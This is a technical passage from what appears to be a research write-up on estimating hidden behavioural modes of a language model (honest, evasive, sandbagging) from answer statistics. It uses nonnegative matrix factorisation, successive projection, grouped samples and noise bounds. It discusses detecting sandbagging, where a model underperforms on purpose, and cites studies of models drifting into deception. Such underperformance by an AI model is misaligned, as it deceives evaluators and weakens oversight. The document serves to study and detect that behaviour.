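A pass proves that no other minimum-volume solution fits the reconstructed data, but the estimated modes may still be wrong. In the example with 10% honest answers everywhere, the wrong triangle would pass, because the estimated honest share would be zero in the contexts where the true share is 10%. The evaluator needs some other reason to believe that honesty was absent in those contexts.

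### Six contexts at the borderline

The condition fails in the following small example. Three modes each favour one type of answer, and six contexts each mix two of these modes in the ratio 2 to 1. The table gives the expected number of answers of each type in 15 samples from each mode, both for these modes and for a second set.

| Mode | Correct | Vague | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favours correct answers | 9 | 3 | 3 |
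| Favours vague answers | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Favours wrong answers | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Avoids correct answers | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoids vague answers | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Avoids wrong answers | 7 | 7 | 1 |

A context with two thirds of the first mode and one third of the second has 7 correct, 5 vague and 3 wrong answers. Mixing one third of the mode that avoids vague answers with two thirds of the mode that avoids wrong ones gives the same counts. The other five contexts have these counts in different orders, and both sets of modes fit all six contexts exactly.

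The six contexts form a regular hexagon whose sides just touch the disc. The modes that avoid an answer form the same triangle as the modes that favour one, turned by 180 degrees. The two triangles have equal areas, so the smallest-simplex rule doesn't distinguish between them. Only one triangle includes a mode that is usually wrong, which might be sandbagging.

If the contexts mix the modes 7 to 3 instead, they fall outside the second triangle, because one of its modes would need a share of about −3% in each context. Enlarging that triangle until it contains them would make its area 21% greater than the true triangle's, so the rule picks the true modes. If the ratio is 6 to 4, a turned triangle with only 64% of the true area contains all six contexts, so the rule returns the wrong modes.

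Non-negativity can sometimes rule out the second triangle at 2 to 1. It does so for the honest, evasive and sandbagging modes in the first table, because one corner would be a mode that is wrong in −10% of samples and another would be a mode that is vague in −17%. In general, the second triangle is possible only if no mode gives any type of answer more than twice as often as the other two modes combined. In the table of favoured and avoided answers, each mode gives its favourite 9 times and the limit is 12, so non-negativity doesn't rule out the second triangle there.

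Under stricter conditions, non-negativity is enough without a rule about volume. According to a theorem that Gillis and Luce cite, the solution is unique if the shares and the endmembers are both sufficiently scattered. For three modes, this requires each mode to have at least two answer types that it never gives. *Iterative Geometric Structure Guided Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Scheme for Bulk Tissue RNA-seq* uses this theorem to separate mixtures in gene-expression data, because requiring separability on both sides would be "too strong for practical applications".

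A language model may rarely satisfy even the weaker version, since most modes probably produce most types of answer occasionally. Javadi and Montanari describe the same difficulty with the infrared spectra of four chemicals. None of the spectra contains a zero, so the simplex they form can always be enlarged slightly and remain non-negative. In their simulation with 250 mixtures, ordinary nonnegative matrix factorisation fitted the data almost perfectly but recovered the wrong spectra.

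### Joint irreducibility: conditions on the modes themselves

Separability and scattering are mainly requirements on the contexts. Katz-Samuels and colleagues place most of the burden on the modes instead. Their mutual contamination model treats each context as a distribution over responses,

$$\tilde P_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_{ij} P_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the distribution of mode $j$ and $\pi_{ij}$ is its share in context $i$. The responses can be categories, numbers or embeddings.

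A distribution $G$ is irreducible with respect to $H$ if $G$ can't be written as a mixture that contains any positive share of $H$. The largest possible share of $H$ in $G$ is

$$\kappa^*(G \mid H) = \inf_{C:\,H(C)>0} \frac{G(C)}{H(C)},$$

the smallest ratio between their probabilities for any set of responses $C$. If evasive answers use some phrase 50% of the time and honest answers use it 5% of the time, the honest mode contains at most a 10% share of the evasive one.

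The modes are jointly irreducible if no mixture of some modes contains any share of a mixture of the others. Equivalently, whenever $\sum_j \gamma_j P_j$ is a probability distribution, all the weights $\gamma_j$ are non-negative. Subtracting any amount of one mode from a mixture of the others therefore produces a negative probability somewhere.

Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove that the modes are then recoverable, up to their order, if their columns of shares are linearly independent. This requires at least as many contexts as modes, but no context has to be pure. For two modes, two contexts with different shares are enough, and the algorithm subtracts as much of each context from the other as possible and rescales what is left.

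We can try this on the honest mode (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and the evasive mode (0.10, 0.90, 0.00). Suppose that one context is 70% honest and the other is 30% honest:

| Step | Correct | Vague | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context 1: 70% honest, 30% evasive | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Context 2: 30% honest, 70% evasive | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Context 2 after subtracting context 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
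| Context 1 after subtracting context 2 | 0.8875 | 0.00 | 0.1125 |

The algorithm recovers the evasive mode exactly, because only the honest mode gives wrong answers and the subtraction can continue until none remain. It recovers the honest mode incorrectly, as one that never gives vague answers. Both modes give vague answers, but the algorithm assigns all of them to the evasive mode, so it would describe a completely honest context as 11% evasive.

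When responses fall into a finite number of types, joint irreducibility holds exactly when every mode has a response type that no other mode ever gives. Here the evasive mode has no such type. The evaluator could look for a finer category, such as replies that attribute every view to "some people", and check whether honest answers ever fall into it. This won't work if every evasive reply, such as "I don't know", could also be an honest reply with the same wording. Separating the modes then requires more information, such as grouped samples (several outputs known to come from the same hidden mode).

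Joint irreducibility is easier to satisfy with continuous measurements, because two modes can produce the same range of values and still meet the condition. Katz-Samuels and colleagues give the example of normal distributions with the same variance and different means. Suppose the lengths of honest and evasive answers are normally distributed, with means of 40 and 120 words and a standard deviation of 30. Any length is possible under either mode, but a 160-word answer is about 1,200 times as likely under the evasive one. This ratio grows without limit for longer answers, and the reverse ratio does the same for shorter ones, so neither mode can be a mixture that contains the other. Modes can therefore share wording and still be jointly irreducible, provided that each has some responses that are overwhelmingly more likely under it than under the other. Such responses may be rare, however, which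 would make the ratios hard to estimate from finite samples.

In *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models*, Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) assume that a method should return the most extreme modes that fit, meaning that no alternative solution reaches outside their simplex. They prove that each mode must then be irreducible with respect to every mixture of the others. Joint irreducibility is only slightly stronger than this necessary condition.

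This rule is nearly the opposite of choosing the smallest simplex. In the first example, where sandbagging shares range from 30% to 70%, the smallest-simplex rule makes the modes as similar as the data allow, while subtraction makes them as different as probabilities allow. For the context that is really 65% sandbagging, the smallest-simplex rule gives 87.5% and subtraction gives 40%. An evaluator who doesn't trust either condition can run both methods and treat a large gap between their estimates as a sign that the data don't determine the modes.

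### Choosing the modes closest to the data

Javadi and Montanari propose choosing the set of modes closest to the convex hull of the data, among all sets whose own hull contains the profiles. Archetypal analysis forces this distance to zero, while their method allows modes outside that hull but penalises their distance from it.

Let $H_0$ be the true modes, $X_0$ the noiseless profiles and $H$ any other set of modes whose hull contains the profiles. Let $\mathscr{D}(H,X_0)$ be the sum of the squared distances from each mode in $H$ to the hull of the data, and define the other distances similarly. The uniqueness condition is that, for some $\alpha > 0$ and every such $H$,

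$$\mathscr{D}(H,X_0)^{1/2} \ge \mathscr{D}(H_0,X_0)^{1/2} + \alpha\left[\mathscr{D}(H,H_0)^{1/2} + \mathscr{D}(H_0,H)^{1/2}\right].$$

This means that every rival set of modes must be further from the data than the true modes are, by a margin that grows with how much it differs from them. The constant $\alpha$ measures how well the data distinguish the true modes from their rivals. It is at most 1, and equals 1 when every mode has a pure context. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, some very different set of modes is almost as close to the data as the true one, and a little noise may make the method choose it.

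The six contexts with a ratio of 2 to 1 fail this test because the two triangles in the table of favoured and avoided answers are equally far from the hexagon, so no positive $\alpha$ works. Two modes without pure contexts also fail, because the two most extreme contexts are at distance zero from the data, while the true modes are farther away.

The condition can hold without pure contexts when there are more modes. In a two-dimensional example with three archetypes and 500 points, Javadi and Montanari first ran the successive projection algorithm, which chose points inside the true triangle. Archetypal analysis improved the estimates slightly, and adding a small distance penalty improved them much more. An evaluator's practical aim is still to collect contexts whose mixtures lie close to each mode's corner. No simple count of contexts guarantees the condition, and checking it directly would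 require knowing the true modes.

### Putting names to the modes

Even when a theorem guarantees that the modes are correct, the evaluator gets $K$ profiles in no particular order, with no label to show which is honest. Topic modelling has the same problem, but the words in a topic help identify it. Fu and colleagues show five topics that an algorithm with an identifiability guarantee extracted from 1,683 news articles. One includes "bulls", "jazz", "nba" and "finals", which a reader can easily recognise as the 1997 basketball championship. A profile of correct, vague and wrong answers offers far fewer clues. A mode that is correct 80% of the time could be honest, or it could belong to a model that knows nearly everything and deliberately gets some questions wrong.

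The number of modes, $K$, also affects which modes are recovered. On an image of a Texas supermarket, Vu Thanh and Gillis found that a solution with four endmembers combined asphalt and soil, while one with five separated them. A sixth endmember separated grass from dry grass, although the usual reference solution has two kinds of roof instead. In another image, an extra endmember was a combination of trees and soil. An evaluator could similarly find a profile that combines evasion with honest uncertainty. A uniqueness theorem for a fixed $K$ doesn't determine which $K$ to use.

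The evaluator has to name the modes using what they know about the contexts. If there are two jointly irreducible modes and the evaluator knows which context contains more sandbagging, they can recover the sandbagging distribution and label it correctly, by a theorem that Katz-Samuels and colleagues cite. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also show that, with more modes, it can be enough to know which modes occur in each context, without knowing their shares. This requires that no two modes occur in exactly the same contexts.

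This knowledge has to be correct, and a model told to sandbag may not do it. If an evaluator had labelled Llama-3-8B's instructed runs in Cacioli's experiment "sandbagging" in advance, they would have applied the label to a preference for the letters E and F.

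## What is gained by sampling several times from the same hidden mode?

All the identifiability conditions so far require several contexts that contain the modes in different shares. Grouped samples, in which all outputs in a group come from the same hidden mode, remove this requirement. Large enough groups make it possible to recover the modes and their shares from a single prompt, even when no context is pure.

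Groups carry more information than single answers because outputs from the same mode tend to be alike. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly. If it has only one mode, two answers in a group are both correct 36% of the time. If half the groups come from a mode with 90% accuracy and half from a mode with 30% accuracy, both answers are correct in (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 45% of groups. Single answers are correct 60% of the time in either case, so pairs are needed to tell the two cases apart.

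In general, a group of $g$ outputs has the probability

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_g) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\, P_k(y_1)\,P_k(y_2)\cdots P_k(y_g),$$

where $P_k$ is the distribution of mode $k$ and $a_k$ is its share. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the outputs are independent once the mode is fixed. With $g = 1$, this is the ordinary mixing equation.

### Why pairs are not enough

Pairs can show that there is more than one mode without showing what the modes are. Suppose that one mode has 82.5% accuracy and a 64% share, and the other has 20% accuracy and a 36% share. Again 60% of single answers are correct, and both answers are correct in 45% of pairs. The more accurate mode could have any share from 36% to 80% and still produce these results. With a 36% share, it is always right and the other mode is right 37.5% of the time. With an 80% share, it is right 75% of the time and the other mode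 is always wrong, which would look much more like sandbagging.

A third answer settles the matter. These are the probabilities for groups of three:

| Correct answers | Accuracies 0.9 and 0.3, equal shares | Accuracies 0.825 and 0.2, shares 0.64 and 0.36 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 0.378 | 0.362 |
| Two | 0.216 | 0.263 |
| One | 0.234 | 0.187 |
| None | 0.172 | 0.188 |

An evaluator who counted only the triples with three correct answers would need about 3,800 triples for the gap of 0.016 to reach two standard errors. Counting those with exactly two correct answers instead would require 300 to 350, because the gap is larger, at 0.047. A likelihood-ratio test that uses all four rows would require about 180.

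The evaluator can also calculate the accuracies directly. Let $s$ be the sum of the two accuracies and $t$ their product. Each accuracy $z$ then satisfies $z^2 = sz - t$, and therefore also $z^3 = sz^2 - tz$. Averaging these equations over the modes gives

$$0.45 = 0.6s - t, \qquad 0.378 = 0.45s - 0.6t.$$

The solution is $s = 1.2$ and $t = 0.27$, so the accuracies are 0.9 and 0.3. The calculation is sensitive to noise, since an error of 0.01 in the 0.378 changes $s$ by 0.11.

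Groups also help assign answers to modes. If two modes have accuracies of 0.9 and 0.3, a single wrong answer has an 87.5% chance of coming from the less accurate mode. For a group of three wrong answers, the chance is 99.7%.

### How many outputs a group needs

Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved that groups of $2K-1$ outputs identify $K$ modes, whatever their distributions, and that groups of $2K-2$ can fail. They proved the first result by contradiction. If two different sets of $K$ modes produced the same groups, subtracting one mixture from the other would give a weighted sum of up to $2K$ group distributions that equals zero. But the group distributions of $2K$ different modes are linearly independent when each group has $2K-1$ outputs, so no such sum exists.

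The argument fails with one fewer output per group. If answers are only right or wrong, the number of correct answers in a group of $2K-2$ can take $2K-1$ values, from 0 to $2K-2$. The distributions of $2K$ modes over these values can't all be linearly independent, so two different mixtures of $K$ modes can give the same distribution. For example, with $K = 2$, a mixture of modes with accuracies 0.9 and 0.3 can match one with accuracies 0.825 and 0.2.

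Smaller groups are enough if the modes' distributions are sufficiently different. Vandermeulen and Scott (2016), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, showed that three outputs suffice for any number of linearly independent modes, and two for jointly irreducible ones. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, filled in the range between the general case and linear independence. If every set of $r$ modes is linearly independent, the modes are identifiable when

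$$g \ge \frac{2K-1}{r-1},$$

and no smaller group size works in every case. For four modes, such as honest, evasive, sandbagging and persona-shifted, the requirements are:

| Condition on the modes | Outputs per group | For four modes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All different | $2K-1$ | 7 |
| Every three linearly independent | $(2K-1)/2$, rounded up | 4 |
| All linearly independent | 3 | 3 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 |

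The number of answer types limits which row applies. If the evaluator records only correct, vague and wrong answers, each mode's profile has three entries, so four profiles can't be linearly independent. Any three of them probably will be linearly independent, though, so groups of four answers are enough. If the evaluator records only right and wrong answers, it needs groups of seven. Grouping can therefore identify four modes from fewer than four answer types, which ungrouped profiles can't do.

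These group sizes rule out other explanations with $K$ modes or fewer. Ruling out explanations with more modes as well can take larger groups. This requires $2K$ outputs per group in general, four if the modes are linearly independent, and still only two if they are jointly irreducible. So if a model has two modes, the evaluator can use triples to rule out any other pair of modes, but may need groups of four to rule out a mixture of three.

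### Asking different questions

The theorems assume that every output in a group has the same distribution, as when the evaluator repeats one question. Latent class models, which social scientists use to find types of respondents in surveys, do not need this assumption. They assume that each respondent belongs to one hidden class (here, a mode) and that answers to different questions are independent within a class. The probability of an answer depends on the question as well as the mode, so $P_k(y_j)$ becomes $P_{kj}(y_j)$.

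Two questions give a two-way table, which has the same ambiguity as nonnegative matrix factorisation. Three questions often remove it. By a theorem of Kruskal's that Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher use, the modes are identifiable if

$$r_1 + r_2 + r_3 \ge 2K + 2,$$

where every set of $r_j$ modes has linearly independent answer distributions on question $j$. For right-or-wrong questions, each $r_j$ is at most 2, so three questions can identify only two modes.

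The evaluator can get around this limit by treating two right-or-wrong questions as one question with four possible answers. Five questions, bundled as two, two and one, can have $r$ values of 4, 4 and 2, which is just enough for four modes, whereas repeating a single question would take seven outputs. The saving grows with the number of modes. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) credits Allman and colleagues with showing that the number of questions only has to grow in proportion to $\log K$.

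That result holds for all but exceptional combinations of accuracies. *Source Identification for Mixtures of Product Distributions* (2020) covers the exceptions too, showing that $2K-1$ questions are sufficient and in general necessary, provided that each question has a different accuracy under every mode. Similar accuracies also increase the number of groups needed to find the modes. *Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (2023) shows that if the accuracies differ by only $\zeta$, this number can be at least $1/(K\zeta)$ raised to a power proportional to $K$.

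### Estimating modes from pairs

For answers that don't fall into a few categories, *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott, 2020) develops a method that makes no assumption about the shape of the modes. One application is detecting nuclear radiation, where two detectors placed side by side can measure two particles from the same unknown source.

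The method represents each mode as a weighted sum of small bumps centred on observed data points. It adjusts the weights and the modes' shares until the fitted distribution of pairs is as close as possible to the observed one. If pairs are enough to identify the modes, as they are when the modes are jointly irreducible, the estimates converge on the true modes as the number of pairs grows. The analyst has to specify the number of modes in advance. The optimisation problem isn't convex, so in practice the algorithm also needs a good starting point.

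The method separated heavily overlapping clusters in artificial data better than four alternatives, including one that used groups of three. Ritchie and colleagues also applied it to 1.7 million word pairs, each taken from a single tweet by a Russian troll account. It scored 0.456 on a measure of how well the words in a topic belong together, while two specialised methods scored 0.493 and 0.435.

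An evaluator could use pairs of embedded answers in the same way, but would first have to reduce the embeddings to a few dimensions, as Ritchie and colleagues reduced theirs to 10. The convergence proof requires $n\sigma^{4d}$ to grow faster than $\log n$ as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, where $n$ is the number of pairs, $\sigma$ is the width of the bumps and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With hundreds of dimensions, that would take an impossible amount of data.

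### Groups that share a chain of thought

The evaluator still has to get outputs that share a mode. One way is to fix a chain of thought and sample several answers after it, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. The answers are then independent given the chain, because the model generates each one separately from the same text.

Fixing part of the chain may be enough. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) sampled eight chains per prompt from four reasoning models, cut them at various points and generated eight answers from each prefix. They measured disagreement as the average of $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the fraction of refusals after a prefix, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. Every model scored below 0.2 when only the first 20% of the chain was fixed. We'd expect a score of about 0.2 if one answer in 16 differed from the usual outcome.

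This doesn't show that the first fifth of the chain decided the outcome, since many prompts probably had a predictable outcome from the start. When Ri and colleagues switched the reasoning off, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts.

A more serious problem is that fixing the chain of thought can hold more than the mode constant. Suppose an honest model solves a certain maths problem 80% of the time, and always works out the answer in its chain of thought. All the answers sampled after one chain will be the same. The evaluator will find that 80% of the groups of answers are entirely correct and 20% entirely wrong, and applying the theorems will give two modes, one always right and one always wrong. The calculation is correct, but the two modes are just chains that reach the right answer and chains that don't, so the evaluator might report 20% sandbagging in a completely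 honest model.

Cutting the chain before it reaches an answer could avoid this. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that the likelihood of a model's final answer rises sharply at one point in the reasoning and then stabilises. The evaluator would want to cut before that point but after the model has settled on a behaviour. But there may be no such place. In Merrill and Srivastava's experiments, the sentences that tipped a model into deception came on average more than halfway through the reasoning.

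### Groups that share a conversation

Asking several questions in one conversation avoids sharing a worked-out answer, but each answer can then influence the later ones. In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice question in 30 separate conversations and 30 times in a row in one conversation. When the question called for a random choice, GPT-4o gave its favourite answer 77% of the time in separate conversations but only 29% of the time in one conversation. If each conversation had a hidden mode and its answers were otherwise independent, the average frequency would have been the same in both settings.

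Models can also become more consistent when their earlier answers are in the conversation. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, and inserted errors into the earlier totals. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The errors did not affect models that reasoned before answering.

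Reasoning protects a model less when it attempts the same problem again. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed reasoning models a wrong solution and told them to check it before writing their own. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 17.5%. Performance still dropped substantially on most tests when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) found that the harm increased when a mistake appeared five times in the conversation instead of once. An evaluator who uses conversations should therefore ask different questions and preferably test a reasoning model.

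This kind of influence can look exactly like a hidden mode. Suppose a model with no hidden modes has a 60% chance of getting the first question right. On each later question, its chance is 75% if its last answer was right and 37.5% if it was wrong. Its overall accuracy is 60% on every question, and both answers in the first pair are correct 45% of the time, just as with the two modes at the beginning. The first three answers are all correct in 33.75% of conversations. From these rates, the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the model has one mode with an 80% share that is right 75% of the time and another with a 20% share that is always wrong.

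The order of the answers reveals this. If, within each mode, all the questions are equally difficult, a mixture of modes makes "right, wrong, right" as likely as "right, right, wrong". Here their probabilities are 5.6% and 11.3%, a gap that would reach two standard errors with about 210 conversations.

Passing this check doesn't prove that there is a mode. All orders can also be equally likely if every earlier answer has the same influence, however long ago the model gave it. De Finetti's theorem, which Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher mention, shows that an infinite sequence whose order doesn't matter behaves as if the answers were drawn independently given some hidden variable. But that variable can take a continuous range of values, and it may not correspond to anything the model decided.

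Shkolnikov's argument implies that only the text can carry a choice from one question to the next in a conversation. If the earlier answers are the only record of the mode, the model has to be influenced by them to stay in it, so the answers are not independent.

The evaluator could instead establish the mode in the text before asking any questions. They would describe the test, let the model reason its way to a plan, then ask a different question in each of several copies of the conversation. None of the answers could influence the others, and the shared reasoning would contain no worked solutions. The model might still change its approach when it sees a particular question, and two plans that both lead to sandbagging might produce different accuracies. To check for differences between plans, the evaluator can collect many answers under each one. If accuracy varies between plans assigned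 to the same mode by more than sampling noise allows, the supposed mode covers a range of behaviours.

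## How much do noise and rare modes distort the result?

The theorems on identifiability treat each context's profile as exact, but an evaluator only has counts from a limited number of samples. If an answer type has probability $p$ and the evaluator draws $r$ independent samples, the observed frequency has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}.$$

The honest mode in the first table gives wrong answers 10% of the time, so its observed error rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.3 points with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples.

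We can measure the noise in a whole profile by adding up the squared errors for all the answer types. This sum is $(1-\sum p^2)/r$ on average. With 100 samples, the observed profile is typically about 0.04 from the true one in a purely evasive context, 0.06 in an honest one and 0.08 in a sandbagging one. The typical distance can't exceed $1/\sqrt{r}$, however many answer types the evaluator records. A judge whose mistakes vary between contexts adds error that extra samples don't reduce.

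### The most extreme profile is partly the luckiest

Most unmixing algorithms select extreme profiles, and the most extreme profile is usually one that noise has pushed outward. Suppose a model is entirely honest, and an evaluator draws 100 samples in each of 100 contexts. The true error rate is 10% in every context, but the worst context will typically show 18 wrong answers. With the endmembers in the first table, that looks like 20% sandbagging. Adding contexts makes the problem worse. Among 10,000 contexts, the worst will typically show 23 wrong answers, which looks like more than 30% sandbagging.

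*Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues, 2024) shows the same effect with 1,000 noisy points drawn from a triangle. The successive projection algorithm (SPA) returned a triangle that was much too large. The paper also estimates the largest error when the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. For $n$ contexts, this error is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ with only a few measurements per context, and about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ when the number of measurements $d$ is much larger than $\log n$.

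Noise does little harm in contexts that mix the modes thoroughly, because a profile deep inside the simplex can be quite inaccurate and SPA still won't select it. Noise does harm when it pushes a profile outside the simplex or distorts the pure contexts that SPA should select.

### Similar modes and the error bound for SPA

Gillis and Vavasis proved a bound on SPA's error that depends on two quantities. One is $\varepsilon$, the largest distance between the observed and true profiles in any context. The other is the conditioning of the endmembers,

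$$\kappa = \frac{\max_k \|m_k\|}{\sigma_{\min}(\mathbf{M})},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(\mathbf{M})$ is the smallest singular value of the endmember matrix, meaning the shortest length that $\mathbf{M}v$ can have when $v$ has length 1. It is close to zero when one endmember is nearly a combination of the others, so similar modes make $\kappa$ large.

As Jin and colleagues state the result, SPA's error in every endmember is at most $(1+80\kappa^2)\,\varepsilon$ if every mode has a pure context. With up to five modes, the noise must also satisfy

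$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\sigma_{\min}(\mathbf{M})}{4(1+80\kappa^2)}.$$

We can apply this to the honest, evasive and sandbagging modes from the first table, and then to a subtler form of sandbagging that is only a quarter as far from the honest mode:

| | Clear sandbagging | Subtle sandbagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, vague, wrong | 0.40, 0.10, 0.50 | 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 |
| Conditioning $\kappa$ | 2.4 | 10.9 |
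| Guaranteed error | 465 times the noise | 9,500 times the noise |
| Largest noise allowed | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

These limits are far too strict for planning an experiment, because even with clear sandbagging, an evaluator would need about 14 million samples per context to reduce the typical counting error to 0.0002. The comparison between the columns is more useful. Making the modes four times as similar multiplies the guaranteed error by 20 and divides the permitted noise by about 90, so the guarantee requires roughly 8,500 times as many samples.

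The distortion is much smaller in easier tasks. Suppose the evaluator already knows the honest and sandbagging endmembers and estimates the shares only from the frequency of wrong answers. An error of 3 percentage points in that frequency then becomes an error of 7.5 points in the share when sandbagging is clear, and 30 points when it is subtle. The evaluator would need sixteen times as many samples to estimate the share as accurately in the subtle case as in the clear one.

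The error can grow in proportion to $\kappa^2\varepsilon$, so a better proof could not remove the factor of $\kappa^2$. In *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, Barbarino and Gillis construct an example of this with three modes and four contexts. SPA selects the first endmember correctly. But noise has slightly shortened the other two pure profiles and lengthened a mixture, so that all three have the same length after the projection, and SPA can then pick the mixture.

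Barbarino and Gillis also found cases where SPA does better. Its first endmember has an error of at most $33\kappa\varepsilon$ if the noise is small enough. With only two modes, both errors grow with $\kappa$ instead of $\kappa^2$. The same holds for three modes if the evaluator replaces the first projection by subtracting the first selected profile from all the others. For any number of modes, the evaluator can get the same improvement by running SPA twice, transforming the data before the second run so that the endmembers from the first run have equal length and are at right angles to each other.

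However, these refinements help little when the measurements barely separate the modes. In simulations with ten endmembers and 40 measurements, SPA found every pure point in all 30 datasets at noise levels up to about 14% of the signal. When the endmembers were very badly conditioned, the limit fell to 0.0005%, and running SPA twice raised it only to 0.002%. An evaluator in this position would gain more by recording another feature of the answers that differs between the two modes.

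### Removing noise before the search

Jin and colleagues try to reduce the noise before running SPA. Their method, pseudo-point SPA (pp-SPA), starts by finding the flat surface with $K-1$ dimensions that best fits the profiles and moving each profile to the nearest point on it. This removes the noise at right angles to the surface. For example, with two modes and the ten answer letters in Cacioli's tests, the surface is a line. If the letters were about equally common, moving the profiles onto the right line would remove eight ninths of the squared noise, leaving a third of the original error.

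The second step replaces each profile with the average of the profiles within a set distance, and deletes any profile with too few neighbours. This pulls stray points back towards the simplex. In simulations with three corners, 1,000 points and up to 50 measurements per point, each step alone reduced SPA's error, and the two together reduced it further.

The theory behind pp-SPA is less secure. Jin and colleagues claim that SPA's error bound can use the second smallest singular value, which is often much larger, instead of the smallest. Barbarino and Gillis give a counterexample in which one of two endmembers is the zero vector. SPA selects two slightly different copies of the other endmember and never finds the zero vector.

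Answer frequencies add up to one, so none of their endmembers can be zero, but the projection in pp-SPA creates a related problem by leaving $K$ modes in $K-1$ dimensions. Ordinary SPA uses up one dimension with each selection, so it can find only two of a triangle's three corners in a plane. The evaluator should therefore finish with the version of SPA that subtracts the first selected profile.

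Knowing the shares in some contexts would also reduce the error. According to *Semi-supervised Vertex Hunting, with Applications in Network and Text Analysis* (2025), knowing them for $N$ contexts divides the error by about $\sqrt{N}$ compared with SPA, a reduction of roughly 80% for 30 contexts, although the advantage shrinks as the number of modes grows. For a language model, researchers can realistically know the shares mainly when they have trained the model to switch modes on a signal.

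### A wider margin for minimum-volume methods

Minimum-volume methods can work without pure contexts if the shares are sufficiently scattered, but this condition isn't enough when there is noise. In the example with six contexts and three modes, a ratio of 7 to 3 made the true triangle the smallest, but only just satisfied the condition. A small error in the profiles could make a very different triangle the smallest.

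Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, proved that the method remains accurate if the contexts leave a margin. Their expanded condition is

$$\Big\{a : a_k \ge 0,\ \sum_k a_k = 1,\ \|a\| \le \tfrac{1}{p}\Big\} \subseteq \operatorname{conv}(a_1,\dots,a_n), \qquad 1 \le p < \sqrt{K-1},$$

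where $\|a\|$ again measures purity. This is the first part of the original condition with the limit on purity raised from $1/\sqrt{K-1}$ to $1/p$. Smaller values of $p$ demand purer contexts, and $p=1$ requires a pure context for every mode. With two modes, only $p=1$ will do.

The method then chooses the smallest simplex that reproduces every profile to within $\varepsilon$. If the noise is small enough, the error in the endmembers is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or to $\varepsilon$ when every mode has a pure context. Counting noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving this bound takes four times as many samples if every mode has a pure context and 16 times as many otherwise.

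The noise the theorem permits falls to zero as $p$ approaches $\sqrt{K-1}$. For six contexts that mix three modes in pairs, $p$ can be as low as 1.37 at a ratio of 7 to 3, and 1.23 at 8 to 2. This small drop in $p$ raises the permitted noise about 19-fold. Reducing the noise by the same factor through sampling alone would take about 370 times as many samples per context, so a little effort to find purer contexts could greatly reduce the sampling needed.

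### How many contexts a noisy simplex requires

Saberi, Najafi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Learning High-dimensional Simplices in Noisy Regimes*, ask how many noisy points are enough to recover a simplex when computing time is no object. They assume that the shares are spread uniformly over all possible mixtures and that the noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation in every direction. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is enough to have

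$$n \approx \frac{K^2}{\eta^2}\; e^{O(K/\mathrm{SNR}^2)}$$

contexts. Here $\eta$ is the permitted error, which for two simplices of equal volume is the fraction of one that lies outside the other. The signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, is the spread of the true profiles divided by the standard deviation of the noise. (In the theorem, $K$ is the number of dimensions, one less than the number of modes, but this doesn't affect the order of magnitude.)

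When the SNR is at least of order $\sqrt{K}$, the exponential is only a constant factor, but it grows very quickly as the SNR falls below that level. The theorem doesn't give the constant in the exponent, but if it were 1 and $K$ were 4, the exponential would multiply the number of contexts by 2.7 at an SNR of 2, by 55 at an SNR of 1 and by almost nine million at an SNR of 0.5. Saberi and colleagues link this to an earlier observation that practical algorithms work almost as well as they do without noise until the SNR falls below some threshold, and then deteriorate sharply.

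Noise also slows learning above the threshold. Li, Guo and Zeng (2026) prove in *Scalable Minimum-Volume Simplex Estimation with Non-asymptotic Analysis* that with any fixed amount of noise, the error can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of contexts. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many contexts, whereas twice as many can be enough without noise.

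The guarantee for their own estimator tolerates noise only up to the order of $\eta^2/K$. To halve $\eta$, an evaluator would need four times as many contexts, and 16 times as many samples in each to cut the noise to a quarter. With eight modes, the proven guarantee begins only at around $10^{11}$ contexts, so these theorems are more useful for comparing designs than for setting a sampling budget.

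Model outputs would break both assumptions that Saberi and colleagues make. If four modes had uniformly spread shares, a given mode would exceed 80% in fewer than one context in 100. Real prompts tend to cluster at the corners, where one mode has nearly all the share. In Larsen's experiment, for example, most of the harmful prompts got the same label on every try. This clustering makes pure contexts for the common modes easy to find, but may leave the region near a rare mode empty.

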